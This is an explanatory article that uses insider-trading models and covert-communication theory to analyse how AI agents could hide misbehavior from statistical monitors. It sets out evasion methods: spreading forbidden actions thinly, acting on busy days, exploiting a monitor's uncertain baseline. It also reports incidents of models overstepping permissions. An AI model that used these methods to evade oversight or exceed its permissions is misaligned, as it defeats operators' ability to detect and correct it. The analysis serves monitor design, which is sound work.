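# Hiding Misbehavior in Normal Activity: What Insider Trading Theory Says About Monitoring AI Agents

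## What does it mean to hide misbehavior in noise?

AI agents are language models that carry out tasks on their own, such as running code, filling in forms and sending messages. They often act thousands of times a day, and nobody watches each step. The companies that run them rely on monitors, which are people or systems that inspect activity and raise an alarm when it looks wrong. A monitor can easily catch blatant misbehavior, but it has more trouble with an agent that misbehaves rarely or a little at a time, because the misdeeds resemble mistakes that occur in honest work. Economists have studied a closely related problem since the 1980s, because a trader with inside information makes money by keeping his trades from standing out among everyone else's.

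Suppose an online shop has an agent handle 5,000 refund requests a day and forbids refunds without proof of purchase. The agent mistakenly breaks this rule in about 1% of requests, for example by misreading a receipt, so it issues about 50 improper refunds on an average day. On some days it also deliberately waives the rule for 14 more customers, perhaps because its training rewarded customer satisfaction. None of these 14 refunds is larger than an ordinary mistake, and an auditor who checks one could easily take it for a misread receipt.

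Real cases are less clear-cut, but AI agents do sometimes take small forbidden actions during routine work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude submitted a sensitive form on a live website without permission. The model also worked around restrictions to reach data behind an access token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to get past limits in its own web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

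### Two overlapping curves

At the end of each day, the shop's monitor receives only the total number of improper refunds, with honest mistakes and deliberate ones mixed together. If honest mistakes happen independently, their daily count follows a bell curve centered on 50 with a standard deviation of about 7, so roughly two days in three fall between 43 and 57. This curve is the baseline, the distribution of activity when nobody is misbehaving. Days with 14 deliberate improper refunds follow a second curve of about the same width, centered on 64. The curves overlap, so a count of 60 could be 60 honest mistakes, or 46 honest mistakes and 14 deliberate refunds.

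The shop has to pick a threshold, the score above which the monitor raises an alarm. The threshold determines the false positive rate (the share of honest cases that raise an alarm) and the detection probability (the share of misbehaving cases that do). The last column of the table assumes the agent misbehaves on one day in a hundred.

| Alarm when the count exceeds | False positive rate | Detection probability | Share of alarms that are real |
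|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 16% | 84% | 5% |
| 64 | 2.3% | 50% | 18% |
| 71 | 0.13% | 16% | 54% |

Raising the threshold puts more of both curves below it, so the shop gets fewer false alarms but misses more misbehavior. Changing the threshold can't reduce one kind of error without increasing the other.

Psychologists developed this framework, signal detection theory, for people who watch for faint signals. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* applies the same two curves to airport screeners. In their primer *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) distinguish the placement of the threshold from sensitivity, the distance between the centers of the two curves. They warn that a falling detection rate alone does not show which of the two has changed. The distinction matters to the shop because it controls only the threshold, while the agent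 controls the distance. If the agent waives the rule for 7 customers instead of 14, the detection probability at a threshold of 64 drops from 50% to 16%, while the false positive rate stays the same.

The last column of the table depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are misbehavior. Over 10,000 days of such work, 100 would involve misbehavior. A threshold of 64 catches 50 of them and raises about 225 false alarms. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), gave an example from computer security with a much lower base rate. A small network produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each touching about ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 are evidence of an attack. Even if a detector flagged every one of these records and had a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, only about two-thirds of its alarms would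 be correct. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be correct, and Axelsson expected the security officer to stop paying attention well before accuracy fell that low.

Known cases of serious misbehavior by AI agents are rarer still. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. To look for others, the company searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs in total, and nothing else as severe. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 conversations raised moderate alerts, many of them from OpenAI's own deliberate tests, and no real conversation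 reached the highest severity level.

Confirmed cases give only a lower bound on the base rate, because they leave out whatever the monitor missed. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents, but that is weak evidence about the transcripts that the first pass never flagged.

### Four roles in a market

So far we have treated misbehavior as fixed, like a disease that a test either finds or misses. But someone who responds to the monitor can shift the second curve toward the baseline, as the agent with 7 refunds did. They can also move the baseline. Axelsson noted that if a system learns normal behavior from observation, an attacker may gradually teach it to accept his activity as ordinary. Models of insider trading include this kind of response from the start.

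*Artificial Insider* (Manabat, 2026) explains that in the United States, a corporate insider breaks the law by trading on material information that is not public. Since a 1997 Supreme Court ruling, an outsider also breaks the law by trading on such information in breach of a duty to its source. Economists use the word "insider" more broadly in their models, for any trader who knows something about an asset's value that the market does not, whether or not a law forbids the trade.

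*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985), the starting point for most later work, models this insider alongside noise traders and a market maker. Noise traders place orders that carry no information about the asset's value, perhaps because they need cash. The market maker is the dealer who sets the price after seeing the order flow, which is buy orders minus sell orders, summed over all traders. If the insider buys 300 shares while the noise traders, on balance, sell 200, the market maker sees a net purchase of 100 and cannot tell how much each contributed. The shop's monitor has the same problem with its daily count.

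Kyle's model has no regulator. His insider hides because a conspicuous order would move the price against him. Later models add a regulator as a fourth role, which in the United States belongs to the Securities and Exchange Commission and, for criminal cases, the Department of Justice. In *Wealth or Stealth?* (Ma, Xia and Zhang, 2025), abnormal trading, surveillance around corporate events or a tip from an informant can prompt an investigation, which gives the regulator access to the insider's own account. The chance of a successful prosecution rises with the size of the order but never reaches certainty. *Insider and stealth trading with dynamic legal risk* (Qiao and Xia, 2026) lets the investigation run while trading is still going on, so an aggressive trade can lead to a prosecution that stops all the insider's further trades.

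Noise causes different problems for market makers and regulators. A market maker sees only total order flow, so how well an insider is hidden depends on how much that total varies by chance. A regulator examines traders one by one, and Ma and colleagues argue that in this case the number of traders hides misconduct more than their trading volume does. An AI company has both problems, because its totals are noisy and people can read very few of its millions of transcripts.

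The insider is a useful model for a monitor's designer because he chooses his trades with the watcher in mind. In Kyle's model, he takes the market maker's pricing rule as given and works out his best order against it. He can't see what the noise traders are ordering at the time, so he knows roughly how he is watched but not exactly how any one order will look to the market maker. He gains from looking ordinary because his profit shrinks as the price moves toward the value he knows the asset has.

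| Market role | Counterpart in monitoring AI agents |
|---|---|
| Insider: trades on private knowledge and adapts to being watched | An agent that takes actions its operator would forbid and adapts to being monitored |
| Noise traders: trade for unrelated reasons | Ordinary work, including honest mistakes |
| Market maker: reacts at once to the combined order flow | An automated monitor that scores activity as it happens and can block an action |
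| Regulator: investigates individual accounts and punishes | People or software that review individual transcripts, and an operator who can retrain or withdraw the model |

Companies already run both kinds of oversight in the lower half of the table. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. The company also runs automated monitors over transcripts of past evaluations. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026), which is about collusion between agents, similarly compares market surveillance teams to overseer agents that watch for anomalies and can slow other agents down or call in a human.

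The match in the table is an assumption that needs testing. The first row is the least certain, because an insider clearly wants money, while an agent may have nothing comparable to gain from going unnoticed.

### Three ways to hide

An insider can break a large trade into many small ones. Kyle's insider trades a little at each auction, so the price reflects his information only gradually. The refund agent could do the same by waiving the rule for one extra customer a day over two weeks. Fourteen extra refunds in one day put the count two standard deviations above its usual level. Spread over fourteen days, they raise each day's count by a seventh of a standard deviation. Even if a monitor adds up all fourteen days, the total is only about half a standard deviation above its usual level. This method takes time, which an insider may not have if the news is about to become public.

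Misbehavior can also be hidden in a few cases among very many, even when each is large compared with the normal variation for a single case. Suppose that ten of 10,000 refund agents each issue 14 extra refunds today. The 10,000 agents together make about 500,000 honest mistakes a day, give or take 700, so an extra 140 would not stand out in the total. Checking each agent separately would not reliably distinguish the ten from the honest agents either. About five of the ten will exceed a count of 64, but so will about 227 honest agents, by chance.

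Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, studied this situation in general form. They asked when a monitor can tell that a small fraction of a large number of measurements are not pure noise. One of their examples is covert radio communication, where a few frequencies carry slightly more power than usual and the frequencies in use keep changing. They concentrated on cases in which the affected measurements are too few to shift the total noticeably and too weak to stand out from the highest pure-noise measurements. For 10,000 measurements, that means fewer than about 100 are affected, each raised by less than about 4.3 standard deviations. Detection is still sometimes possible, but the monitor has to check whether slightly more measurements are high than noise alone would produce, and it may detect that some are affected without being able to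 identify which.

The remaining method is to act when background activity is high. On the day after a big sale, the refund agent might handle 20,000 requests instead of 5,000. Honest mistakes then average 200, with a standard deviation of about 14, so the same 14 extra refunds amount to one standard deviation instead of two. To keep its false positive rate at 2.3%, the shop has to raise the threshold to 228, and its chance of catching the agent falls from 50% to 16%. If it leaves the threshold at 64, the alarm goes off on every busy day, whether or not the agent is misbehaving.

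Some informed traders do choose which days to trade. Collin-Dufresne and Fos (2015) studied activist shareholders, who build up a stake in a company to influence its management. Their knowledge of their own plans is valuable private information. These investors tended to buy when the stock was easier to trade. On those days, prices rose, but the standard indicators of informed trading were lower. According to Fos, one likely reason is that heavy uninformed trading reduces the effect of each order on the price. The informed investor therefore trades more, but never enough to cancel out that reduction.

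## How does an informed trader use other people's trades as cover?

Activist shareholders can wait for a busy day, but the insider in Kyle's model has a fixed amount of noise trading to hide behind. He must choose how much to trade so that he uses what he knows without giving it away. Kyle worked out the insider's best order for a single auction, and then for a day with many auctions. Someone who watches only the orders can eventually notice the insider in the single-auction case, but can't notice him at all when trading is continuous.

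### One auction

Suppose a share trades at $50. Only the insider knows its true value now, but everyone will learn it after the auction. To everyone else, the value follows a bell curve centered on $50 with a standard deviation of $10. The noise traders' net order follows another bell curve, centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. The insider and the noise traders submit their orders at the same time, and everyone trades at one price.

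Call the starting price p₀, the true value v, the variance of the value Σ₀ (here 100) and the standard deviation of the noise traders' order σᵤ (here 1,000). Competition between market makers forces the price to equal the expected value of the share, given the order flow. Kyle looked for an equilibrium, meaning a trading rule and a pricing rule that are each correct given the other. He tried rules that are straight lines:

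- The insider orders x = β(v − p₀), so β is the number of shares he buys per dollar of mispricing.
- The price is p = p₀ + λ(x + u), where u is the noise traders' order and λ is the price impact.

The noise averages zero, so the insider expects a price of p₀ + λx and a profit of (v − p₀ − λx)x. Each extra share earns him something, but it also raises the price of all the other shares he is buying. His expected profit peaks at x = (v − p₀)/(2λ), half the quantity that would push the price to the true value, so β = 1/(2λ).

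The market maker knows β but not v, and has to judge how much of the order flow is information. The insider contributes β²Σ₀ to the variance of the flow, and the noise traders contribute σᵤ². The best estimate of the value, found by ordinary regression, moves by

λ = βΣ₀ / (β²Σ₀ + σᵤ²)

for each share of order flow. Putting β = 1/(2λ) into this equation gives β²Σ₀ = σᵤ², and therefore

β = σᵤ/√Σ₀ and λ = 1/(2β) = √Σ₀/(2σᵤ).

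For the $50 share, β is 100 shares per dollar and λ is $0.005 per share. If the true value is $60, the insider buys 1,000 shares and expects to pay $55 and earn $5 on each, for a total profit of $5,000. Buying either 500 or 1,500 shares would earn him $3,750, and buying 2,000 would earn him nothing. The further the value is from $50, the more he trades and earns. His average profit over all possible values is ½σᵤ√Σ₀, which is also $5,000.

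The noise traders pay for this because their own orders move the price against them. They lose λσᵤ², or $5,000, on average, while the market maker breaks even. *The One-Period Kyle Model Has One Equilibrium* (Monteiro and Tourky, 2026) proves that this is the most noise traders could lose to any insider whose strategy the market maker correctly anticipates, and uses that result to show that Kyle's equilibrium is the only one. Kyle had shown only that no other pair of straight-line rules forms an equilibrium.

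The equation β²Σ₀ = σᵤ² also means that the insider's order has the same variance as the noise. Half the variance of the total order flow therefore comes from the insider's information. Observing the auction price reduces the variance of the value from 100 to 50, and in this sense the price reveals half of what the insider knows. The standard deviation falls from $10 to about $7.

If the noise doubles to 2,000 shares, the insider buys 200 shares per dollar of mispricing instead of 100. The price impact halves to $0.0025, and his expected profit doubles to $10,000. The price is exactly as informative as before, because he has doubled his orders too. The amount a trader can hide is proportional to the noise around him.

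All of this cover comes from other people's trades. *Information and Learning in Markets* (Vives, 2009) explains that the insider adds no random orders of his own because, for a given pricing rule, they would only move his total order away from the most profitable size.

### Many auctions

With several auctions in a day, the insider also has to consider how much each order reduces the profit on his later ones. Kyle solved this problem backward from the last auction, where the insider has no later orders to consider.

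Suppose the same share trades in two auctions over the day, with the noise still adding up to 1,000 shares. Under Kyle's equations, the insider buys 47 shares per dollar of mispricing in the first auction, although 77 would earn him the most from that auction alone. In the second auction, he trades for immediate profit and buys 85 shares per dollar of the remaining mispricing.

As auctions become more frequent, the model approaches continuous trading. Let t be the fraction of the day that has passed. The insider then buys at a rate of

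(σᵤ/√Σ₀) × (v − p)/(1 − t)

shares per day. In the example, that is 100 shares per dollar of mispricing at the opening and 200 at midday, and the rate keeps climbing as the close approaches. The remaining variance of the value falls in a straight line, from 100 at the opening to 50 at midday and zero at the close. His information enters the price at a steady rate, and the final price equals the true value.

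The price impact stays constant throughout the day, at λ = √Σ₀/σᵤ. Kyle argues that the insider would exploit any predictable change in it. If the impact were going to fall, he could drive the price up with a modest purchase now and sell at a good average price after the fall. Repeating this on a larger scale would earn him unlimited profits. If the impact were going to rise, he would use all his information early. Orders for the rest of the day would then contain no new information and would not move the price, which contradicts the assumption that the impact rises.

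The table compares the three cases for the $50 share. The noise over the whole day has a standard deviation of 1,000 shares in every column.

| | One auction | Two auctions | Continuous trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price impact per share | $0.005 | $0.0065, then $0.0059 | $0.01 |
| Private information in the final price | 50% | 65% | 100% |
| Insider's expected profit | $5,000 | $6,200 | $10,000 |
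| Standard deviation of the day's order flow | 1,414 | 1,312 | 1,000 |

Continuous trading doubles the insider's profit even though the price impact is twice as large. In a single auction he pays the final price for every share. When he buys in tiny pieces, he pays a low price for the first pieces and a high price only for the last ones. He can also trade during the day against the pricing errors that noise traders cause, so even an insider who learns that the share is worth exactly $50 expects to earn $5,000.

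### What an observer of order flow sees

Suppose an observer sees the order flow but never the true value, and knows the exact baseline, which is noise with a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. In the one-auction model, the insider doubles the variance of the flow, which raises its standard deviation to 1,414 shares. An alarm set for net orders of more than 2,000 shares in either direction would go off 4.6% of the time without an insider and 16% of the time with one. A single auction therefore provides little evidence, but the extra spread would be hard to miss after fifty auctions.

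In the last row of the table, this evidence disappears. The standard deviation falls from 1,312 with two auctions to 1,000 with continuous trading, the same as for noise alone. In that case, the whole record of cumulative flow also has the same probability distribution as it would if the insider had not traded. Economists call this inconspicuous trade, and *Insider trading in discrete time Kyle games* (Kühn and Lorenz, 2023) describes it as a general starting point for finding equilibria in such models.

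The insider can hide his orders among the noise traders' because his are much smaller over a short period. In one ten-thousandth of the day, the noise traders' net order has a standard deviation of 10 shares, while an insider facing a $10 gap at the opening buys a tenth of a share. Noise therefore accounts for practically all the short-run variation in orders. The insider still determines where the price ends up because, as Kyle notes, his trades are correlated from one period to the next and the noise traders' are not.

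An observer cannot detect that correlation by checking whether buying tends to follow buying, because the price has already responded to past orders. After heavy buying, the price has risen to the market maker's new best estimate, and the true value is as likely to be below that estimate as above it. To the observer, the insider is therefore equally likely to buy or sell next, so past order flow does not predict future order flow. The flow also has no extra variation, so the observer cannot distinguish it from noise.

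Kyle derived this for a value that follows a bell curve. Back extended the continuous model to general distributions in *Insider Trading in Continuous Time* (1992). He found that the insider never submits a discrete block of shares and does not match his trades to the noise from moment to moment. *Point process bridges and weak convergence of insider trading models* (2012) reaches a similar result for a market where noise arrives as separate orders, by constructing total demand with the same distribution as the noise.

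If the model in *Identifying Information Asymmetry in Securities Markets* (Back, Crotty and Li, 2017) is right, researchers who try to measure insider trading from buy and sell orders cannot learn how common private news is, however much order data they have. In the model, there may or may not be private news on a given day, and a strategic trader knows whether there is. If news is more likely, the market maker makes the price more sensitive to orders, and the trader responds by trading less aggressively when there is news. The two effects cancel, so the distribution of order flow is the same whether private news is common or rare.

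If the market maker already knows how often news occurs and that an informed trader is active, he can still use a day's order flow to work out what the trader knows. Suppose news arrives on half of all days and is equally likely to be good or bad. With noise of 1,000 shares, the day's cumulative flow then ends above 674 when the news is good, below −674 when it is bad, and in between when there is none. But pure noise would end in each of these ranges just as often, including above 674 on a quarter of days, so the flow gives the market maker no evidence that an informed trader exists.

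### What changes once the true value is known

The insider loses this protection when an observer learns what the share was really worth. In the continuous model the final price equals the true value, and the price has moved by λ for every share of net orders. The cumulative flow at the close must therefore be

(v − p₀)/λ.

If the share turns out to be worth $60, net purchases over the day were exactly 1,000 shares, and if it turns out to be worth $45, net sales were 500. A plot of final order flow against the later change in value over many days forms a straight line. Without an insider, the two are unrelated and the points form a cloud. Even a single day is strong evidence, because noise alone would bring net purchases within 10 shares of 1,000 only about once in 200 days.

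*A New Approach for the Continuous Time Kyle-Back Strategic Insider Equilibrium Problem* (Qiao and Zhang, 2025) describes the path that leads there. For someone who knows the value, cumulative flow is a Brownian bridge, a random path with fixed start and end points. When the value is $60, the flow at midday averages 500 shares with a standard deviation of 500. Pure noise at midday averages zero with a standard deviation of 707. The two distributions still overlap considerably at midday and become easy to tell apart only toward the close.

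Averaged over all the values the share might have, these bridges add up to ordinary noise, which is how the same orders can be undetectable to one observer and obvious to another. *Dynamic Markov bridges motivated by models of insider trading* (2012) separates two conditions. The flow must end at the point given by the insider's information, which maximizes his profit but also exposes him, and it must keep the distribution of pure noise.

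The insider could blur the evidence for someone who later learns the true value by stopping before the price reaches it, but that would cost him money. If the market maker keeps the price impact, λ, at $0.01, Kyle's profit formula implies a loss equal to the average squared gap between final price and true value, divided by 2λ. A typical gap of $5 would cost him $1,250 of his expected $10,000. Final order flow would then miss the line by about 500 shares, still much closer than the 1,400 or so that would be typical without an insider. He can blend into the flow at no cost by changing the pace of his trades, because at a constant price impact, every pace that ends with the price at the true value earns the same expected profit.

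Monitors in general also differ in whether they see only activity or can later match it to outcomes. Suppose the online shop sends a satisfaction survey to a tenth of its refund customers, and the agent can tell in advance who will receive one. If its training rewarded high ratings, it might waive the rule for 14 of those customers and nobody else. The day's total would then be 64 improper refunds, two standard deviations above normal. But matching refunds to surveys would show that 19 of them went to surveyed customers. Honest mistakes usually account for only about five of those a day, give or take two, so 19 is more than six standard deviations above normal.

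However, the shop has to know which outcome to check. In a market, that is obviously the later change in price, because an insider profits from it. If the shop wrongly suspected that the agent was favoring repeat customers, it would match the refunds to the wrong list and find nothing. The shop could also check only after the refunds had gone out, just as the true value of a share becomes public after the insider has traded.

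A regulator may also see the insider's orders separately from the noise traders' orders. Vives describes a model by Huddart, Hughes and Levine in which the insider must disclose each trade before the next round. If he followed Kyle's strategy, his first disclosed order would completely reveal the asset's value, so he adds random trades in every round except the last. In a market with two rounds, half the variance of his first order comes from this deliberate noise. His orders, including the noise, have the same variance as the noise traders' orders. Disclosure still hurts him somewhat, because prices at the start of each later round are more informative than they would be without it.

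### Which assumptions matter

The one-auction model relies heavily on its bell curves. Monteiro and Tourky's proof depends on them, and the two cite an example in which the share has only two possible values and the pricing rule is strongly curved. Kühn and Lorenz found that an equilibrium always exists in markets where values and orders can take only a limited number of sizes, but the insider may have to choose between orders at random. The price may even fall when net purchases rise. Precise figures such as "half the information" therefore depend on Kyle's particular setup, but the insider's basic incentive to trade within the noise does not.

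Continuous trading is also an idealization, because the insider's trading rate grows without limit as the close approaches, and no real trader could manage that. Qiao and Zhang show that a model with a capped trading rate comes close to the same equilibrium. With a finite number of auctions, the camouflage is imperfect, as the table's middle column shows. It is weakest in the last auction, where the insider stops holding back.

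Attitudes to risk also affect how quickly an insider trades. An insider who dislikes risk wants to trade before the price can move against him. In Holden and Subrahmanyam's *Risk aversion, imperfect competition, and long-lived information* (1994), such an insider uses his information early, and the market maker responds with a large price impact at first and a small one later. According to Kühn and Lorenz, the method behind inconspicuous trade no longer works if the market makers dislike risk.

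Kyle's insider knows when his advantage will end, which explains his rush before the close. *Insider Trading with Stochastic Valuation* (Caldentey and Stacchetti, 2007) makes the announcement date unpredictable and lets the insider keep receiving new information. He reveals his initial information gradually until a certain time, even though no deadline forces him to. After that he trades in large volumes and reveals each new piece of information at once, yet still makes a profit. In *Financial equilibrium with asymmetric information and random horizon* (2016), the insider also risks losing his advantage without warning. He waits anyway because price impact tends to fall over time, making later trades cheaper.

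Qiao and Xia note that if the insider faced legal risk, pushing the price all the way to the true value would no longer be his best strategy. Kyle's noise traders keep trading no matter how much they lose. But Caldentey and Stacchetti describe a model by Mendelson and Tunca in which uninformed traders trade less when the value is more uncertain, and the insider has to shrink his orders along with theirs.

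Pacing depends most on the assumption that there is only one insider. Suppose two people know the value of the $50 share and compete in a single auction. Each ignores the harm his order does to the other's profit, and together they buy 141 shares per dollar of mispricing instead of 100. The price then reflects two-thirds of their information, and their combined expected profit falls from $5,000 to about $4,700. They are also more visible, because the variance of the order flow is three times that of the noise instead of twice.

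When insiders compete over repeated auctions, the patient strategy fails because an insider who holds back leaves the profit to his rival. Holden and Subrahmanyam (1992), in *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition*, found that insiders with the same information reveal most of it very rapidly, and all of it immediately as the time between auctions shrinks to zero. Two insiders who could trust each other would earn more by coordinating and trading as one.

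Insiders who each know something different trade more cautiously. Vives explains that rivals learn more from an aggressive trade than the market maker does, because they can combine it with what they already know. Each insider waits for the others to reveal their information first. Back, Cao and Willard (2000), in *Imperfect Competition among Informed Traders*, found that after some point in the day, prices contain less information than they would if a single insider had known everything.

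## How much hidden activity can a statistical monitor detect?

In Kyle's continuous market, order flow has the same distribution with an insider as without one, so no test of the flow alone can detect the insider. But misbehavior usually changes the distribution of what a monitor sees, even if only slightly. Statisticians can use the size of that change to calculate a limit on how well any test can detect the misbehavior.

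### The best possible test

Suppose the refund shop counts 60 improper refunds in a day. That count is about 2.3 times as likely on a day with 14 deliberate ones as on an honest day. This number is the likelihood ratio. Neyman and Pearson proved that raising an alarm when the likelihood ratio exceeds a cut-off gives the highest detection probability of any test with the same false positive rate. In the shop, the ratio rises steadily with the count, so the best test is the threshold the shop already uses.

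Even the best test makes errors. One way to measure them is to add the false positive rate to the miss rate, which is the share of misbehaving cases that raise no alarm. A monitor that ignored its data and flagged 30% of cases at random would have a false positive rate of 30% and a miss rate of 70%, for a sum of 100%. The lowest sum that any test can reach, as Cai and Wu (2018) explain in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, is

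1 − TV(P₀, P₁).

Here P₀ is the baseline distribution of activity, and P₁ is the distribution when someone is misbehaving. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between an event's probability under P₀ and its probability under P₁. It is zero if the distributions are identical and one if they don't overlap.

In the shop example, the probabilities differ most for a count above 57, which occurs on 16% of honest days and 84% of the others. The TV distance is therefore 68%, and the two error rates of any test based on the daily count must add up to at least 32%. The shop may still prefer a threshold of 64, where they add up to 52%, because honest days are much more common. At any threshold, the detection probability can exceed the false positive rate by at most the TV distance. If that distance were only 10%, a monitor with a false positive rate of 1% could catch at most 11%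 of misbehaving cases.

Total variation is hard to calculate for a long record of activity. Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in their survey *Low Probability of Detection Communication*, explain that researchers usually work with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence instead:

D(P₁‖P₀) = ∫ p₁(x) log[p₁(x)/p₀(x)] dx,

where p₀ and p₁ are the densities of the two distributions. This is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio while misbehavior is going on, or in other words, the evidence that a typical observation provides. Its unit is the nat. For a bell curve that shifts by δ standard deviations, the divergence is δ²/2.

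The KL divergence is convenient because evidence from independent observations adds up, so n observations provide n times as much as one. Pinsker's inequality then converts the result into a limit on the distance:

TV ≤ √(D/2).

### The square root law

Suppose an agent takes n actions and a monitor gives each one a score. Scores for honest actions follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, which we call one noise unit. The agent misbehaves slightly in every action, which raises each score by δ. The total hidden activity is H = nδ.

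All n scores together provide nδ²/2 nats of evidence. By Pinsker's inequality,

TV ≤ δ√n/2 = H/(2√n).

If the agent keeps H below 0.2√n, the distance stays below 10% and no test does much better than random flagging. The agent can therefore hide up to about 20 noise units in 10,000 actions, or 200 in a million.

The agent can hide more than this if it accepts a larger risk, and the best test shows how much more. If the agent shifts every score by the same amount, the likelihood ratio depends only on the sum of the scores, so the monitor should add them up. The sum of n honest scores has a standard deviation of √n, because chance errors in opposite directions partly cancel. An alarm set at 2.326√n therefore has a false positive rate of 1%, and it catches the agent half the time when the hidden total is also 2.326√n.

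| Actions monitored | Hidden total at 50% detection (noise units) | Hidden amount per action |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23 | 0.23 |
| 10,000 | 233 | 0.023 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,326 | 0.0023 |

With a hundred times as many actions, the agent can hide ten times as much in total, but only a tenth as much per action. A different detection target changes the multiplier, but the total still grows with the square root of the number of actions. For example, at the same false positive rate, the monitor catches 99% of agents whose hidden total is 4.65√n, or 465 units in 10,000 actions.

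A monitor with enough data can therefore detect any constant rate of misbehavior. It needs about 216,000 actions to catch a shift of 0.01 noise units per action 99% of the time, and each halving of the shift quadruples the number of actions needed. An agent that keeps lowering its rate as the record grows can stay hidden while its total misbehavior increases without limit.

In the refund shop, an agent could hide about 16 improper refunds in a day with an even chance of getting caught. At the same risk, it could hide about 310 over a year, or slightly less than one a day, and almost 1,000 over ten years, or about one every four days. Whether the falling rate is reassuring depends on the kind of harm. The shop's losses are proportional to the number of improper refunds, but an agent that leaks a password may do all its damage in one action.

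### What the law assumes

The square root law comes from the theory of covert communication, in which a sender tries to message a receiver without a warden noticing the transmission. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) proved it for radio in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*. Their sender adds a weak random signal to the background noise, which raises the variance of the warden's readings but not their mean. Over n readings, the total power of the noise varies by chance by roughly a multiple of √n. A signal whose total power stays within that range can carry about √n bits. If the sender tries to send many more bits, either the warden will almost certainly detect the signal or the receiver will be unable to decode it reliably.

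A sender who uses slightly too much power quickly becomes easy to detect as readings accumulate, while extra caution makes him safer only slowly. Yu, Wei and Luo (2020), in *Total Variation Distance Based Performance Analysis of Covert Communication over AWGN Channels*, let the signal's power per reading shrink as the number of readings, n, grows. If the power shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, the total variation distance approaches one exponentially fast. If it shrinks faster than 1/√n, the distance falls toward zero, but much more gradually.

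The same limit applies to rare, full-sized acts. Bloch (2015), in *Covert Communication over Noisy Channels*, found that a sender can use a distinctive signal about √n times in n transmissions without noticeably changing the distribution an observer sees. At the detection target used above, an agent that makes honest mistakes on 1% of requests could add about 230 deliberate ones in a million requests.

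Bloch's proof also requires that anything the misbehavior can produce sometimes occurs in honest work. If honest agents never sent refunds to closed accounts, a single such refund would prove misbehavior, so the agent could not hide even one. At the other extreme, if misbehavior produces exactly the same distribution as honest work, the agent can misbehave in every action without being detected. The law applies between these extremes, where each act of misbehavior provides some evidence but not proof.

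The standard proofs also assume that the observations are independent and that the warden knows the baseline exactly. They assume he may know how the sender chooses when to transmit, but not which moments the sender chose. The shop got this second kind of knowledge from the satisfaction surveys, so it could ignore nine-tenths of requests and reduce the noise by a factor of about three.

However, a sender can transmit more when the warden does not know which few seconds of the day to check, as Bash, Goeckel and colleagues (2015) explain in *Hiding Information in Noise*. The warden has to watch the whole day, including all of its noise, to catch a short message.

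The sender in these models needs a receiver who can decode the message, but an agent that issues improper refunds does not. The calculation for constant shifts applies directly to the refund agent. Results about the number of bits apply only when the misbehavior is itself communication, such as two agents exchanging hidden messages.

### When the monitor is unsure of its baseline

Adding up more scores helps because chance errors cancel, but it doesn't remove a mistake in the baseline. Suppose the baseline for honest scores is an average of zero, but the true average could differ by an unknown amount with a standard deviation of 0.01 noise units. This amount is the same for every action in the record, so its effect on the total grows in proportion to n, while chance variation grows only with √n.

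At 10,000 actions, chance and the baseline contribute equally to the uncertainty, at 100 units each. At a million actions, chance contributes 1,000 units and the baseline 10,000. To keep its false positive rate at 1%, the monitor must raise its threshold from 2,326 to about 23,400 units. An agent can then hide about 0.023 units per action with an even chance of escaping detection, and more data does not reduce that rate.

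In the refund shop, even a small error in estimating the honest mistake rate matters. Suppose the shop knows the rate only to within about 0.05 percentage points, so it could easily be 0.95% or 1.05%. Over a year, this adds an uncertainty of about 910 refunds to the chance variation of about 130, so the agent can hide almost six improper refunds a day instead of one.

Research on radio has found the same loss of protection. *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (2016) shows that a sender can transmit at a constant rate with a low probability of detection if the warden is unsure how strong the background noise is. However, that rate falls to zero as the detection probability the sender will accept approaches zero.

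A warden can try to measure the noise while nobody is transmitting. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) explains that these quiet periods can give him an accurate baseline and remove the sender's advantage. They stop helping if the noise keeps changing, for instance because a separate transmitter, or jammer, varies its power at random. The sender can then still transmit covertly at a constant rate, whatever detector the warden uses. A shop could similarly measure its mistake rate on requests that people have checked by hand, but the measurement would go out of date if receipts changed format or the company updated the agent's software.

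*Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) shows that the square root law holds even when the warden knows everything he could physically learn about the legitimate traffic, including its timing and calibration. The warden subtracts his best estimate of that traffic and tests what remains. The length of the message the sender can hide grows with √n, but it is also proportional to the variance of what remains, so better information that halves this variance also halves the message's length.

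When the variance of the remainder changes over time, the sender's best plan puts four times as much hidden power into periods with twice the variance. A monitor should therefore expect the most hidden activity in the periods when it explains ordinary activity worst. Ahmadi and colleagues assume throughout that the warden knows this variance and exclude cases in which he stays unsure of it.

The other result concerns monitors that know the baseline perfectly but record too little. *From Classical to Quantum Channels* (ZivariFard, Wang and Ashikhmin, 2026) shows that a constant hidden rate is possible when a mixture of other actions can reproduce the baseline. Suppose the warden records only whether each signal passes or fails a check, and the innocent signal fails 20% of the time. If one alternative fails 10% of the time and another fails 30% of the time, an even mixture of the two also fails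 20% of the time. The warden's record then has exactly the same distribution as it would with the innocent signal, so more data cannot help him.

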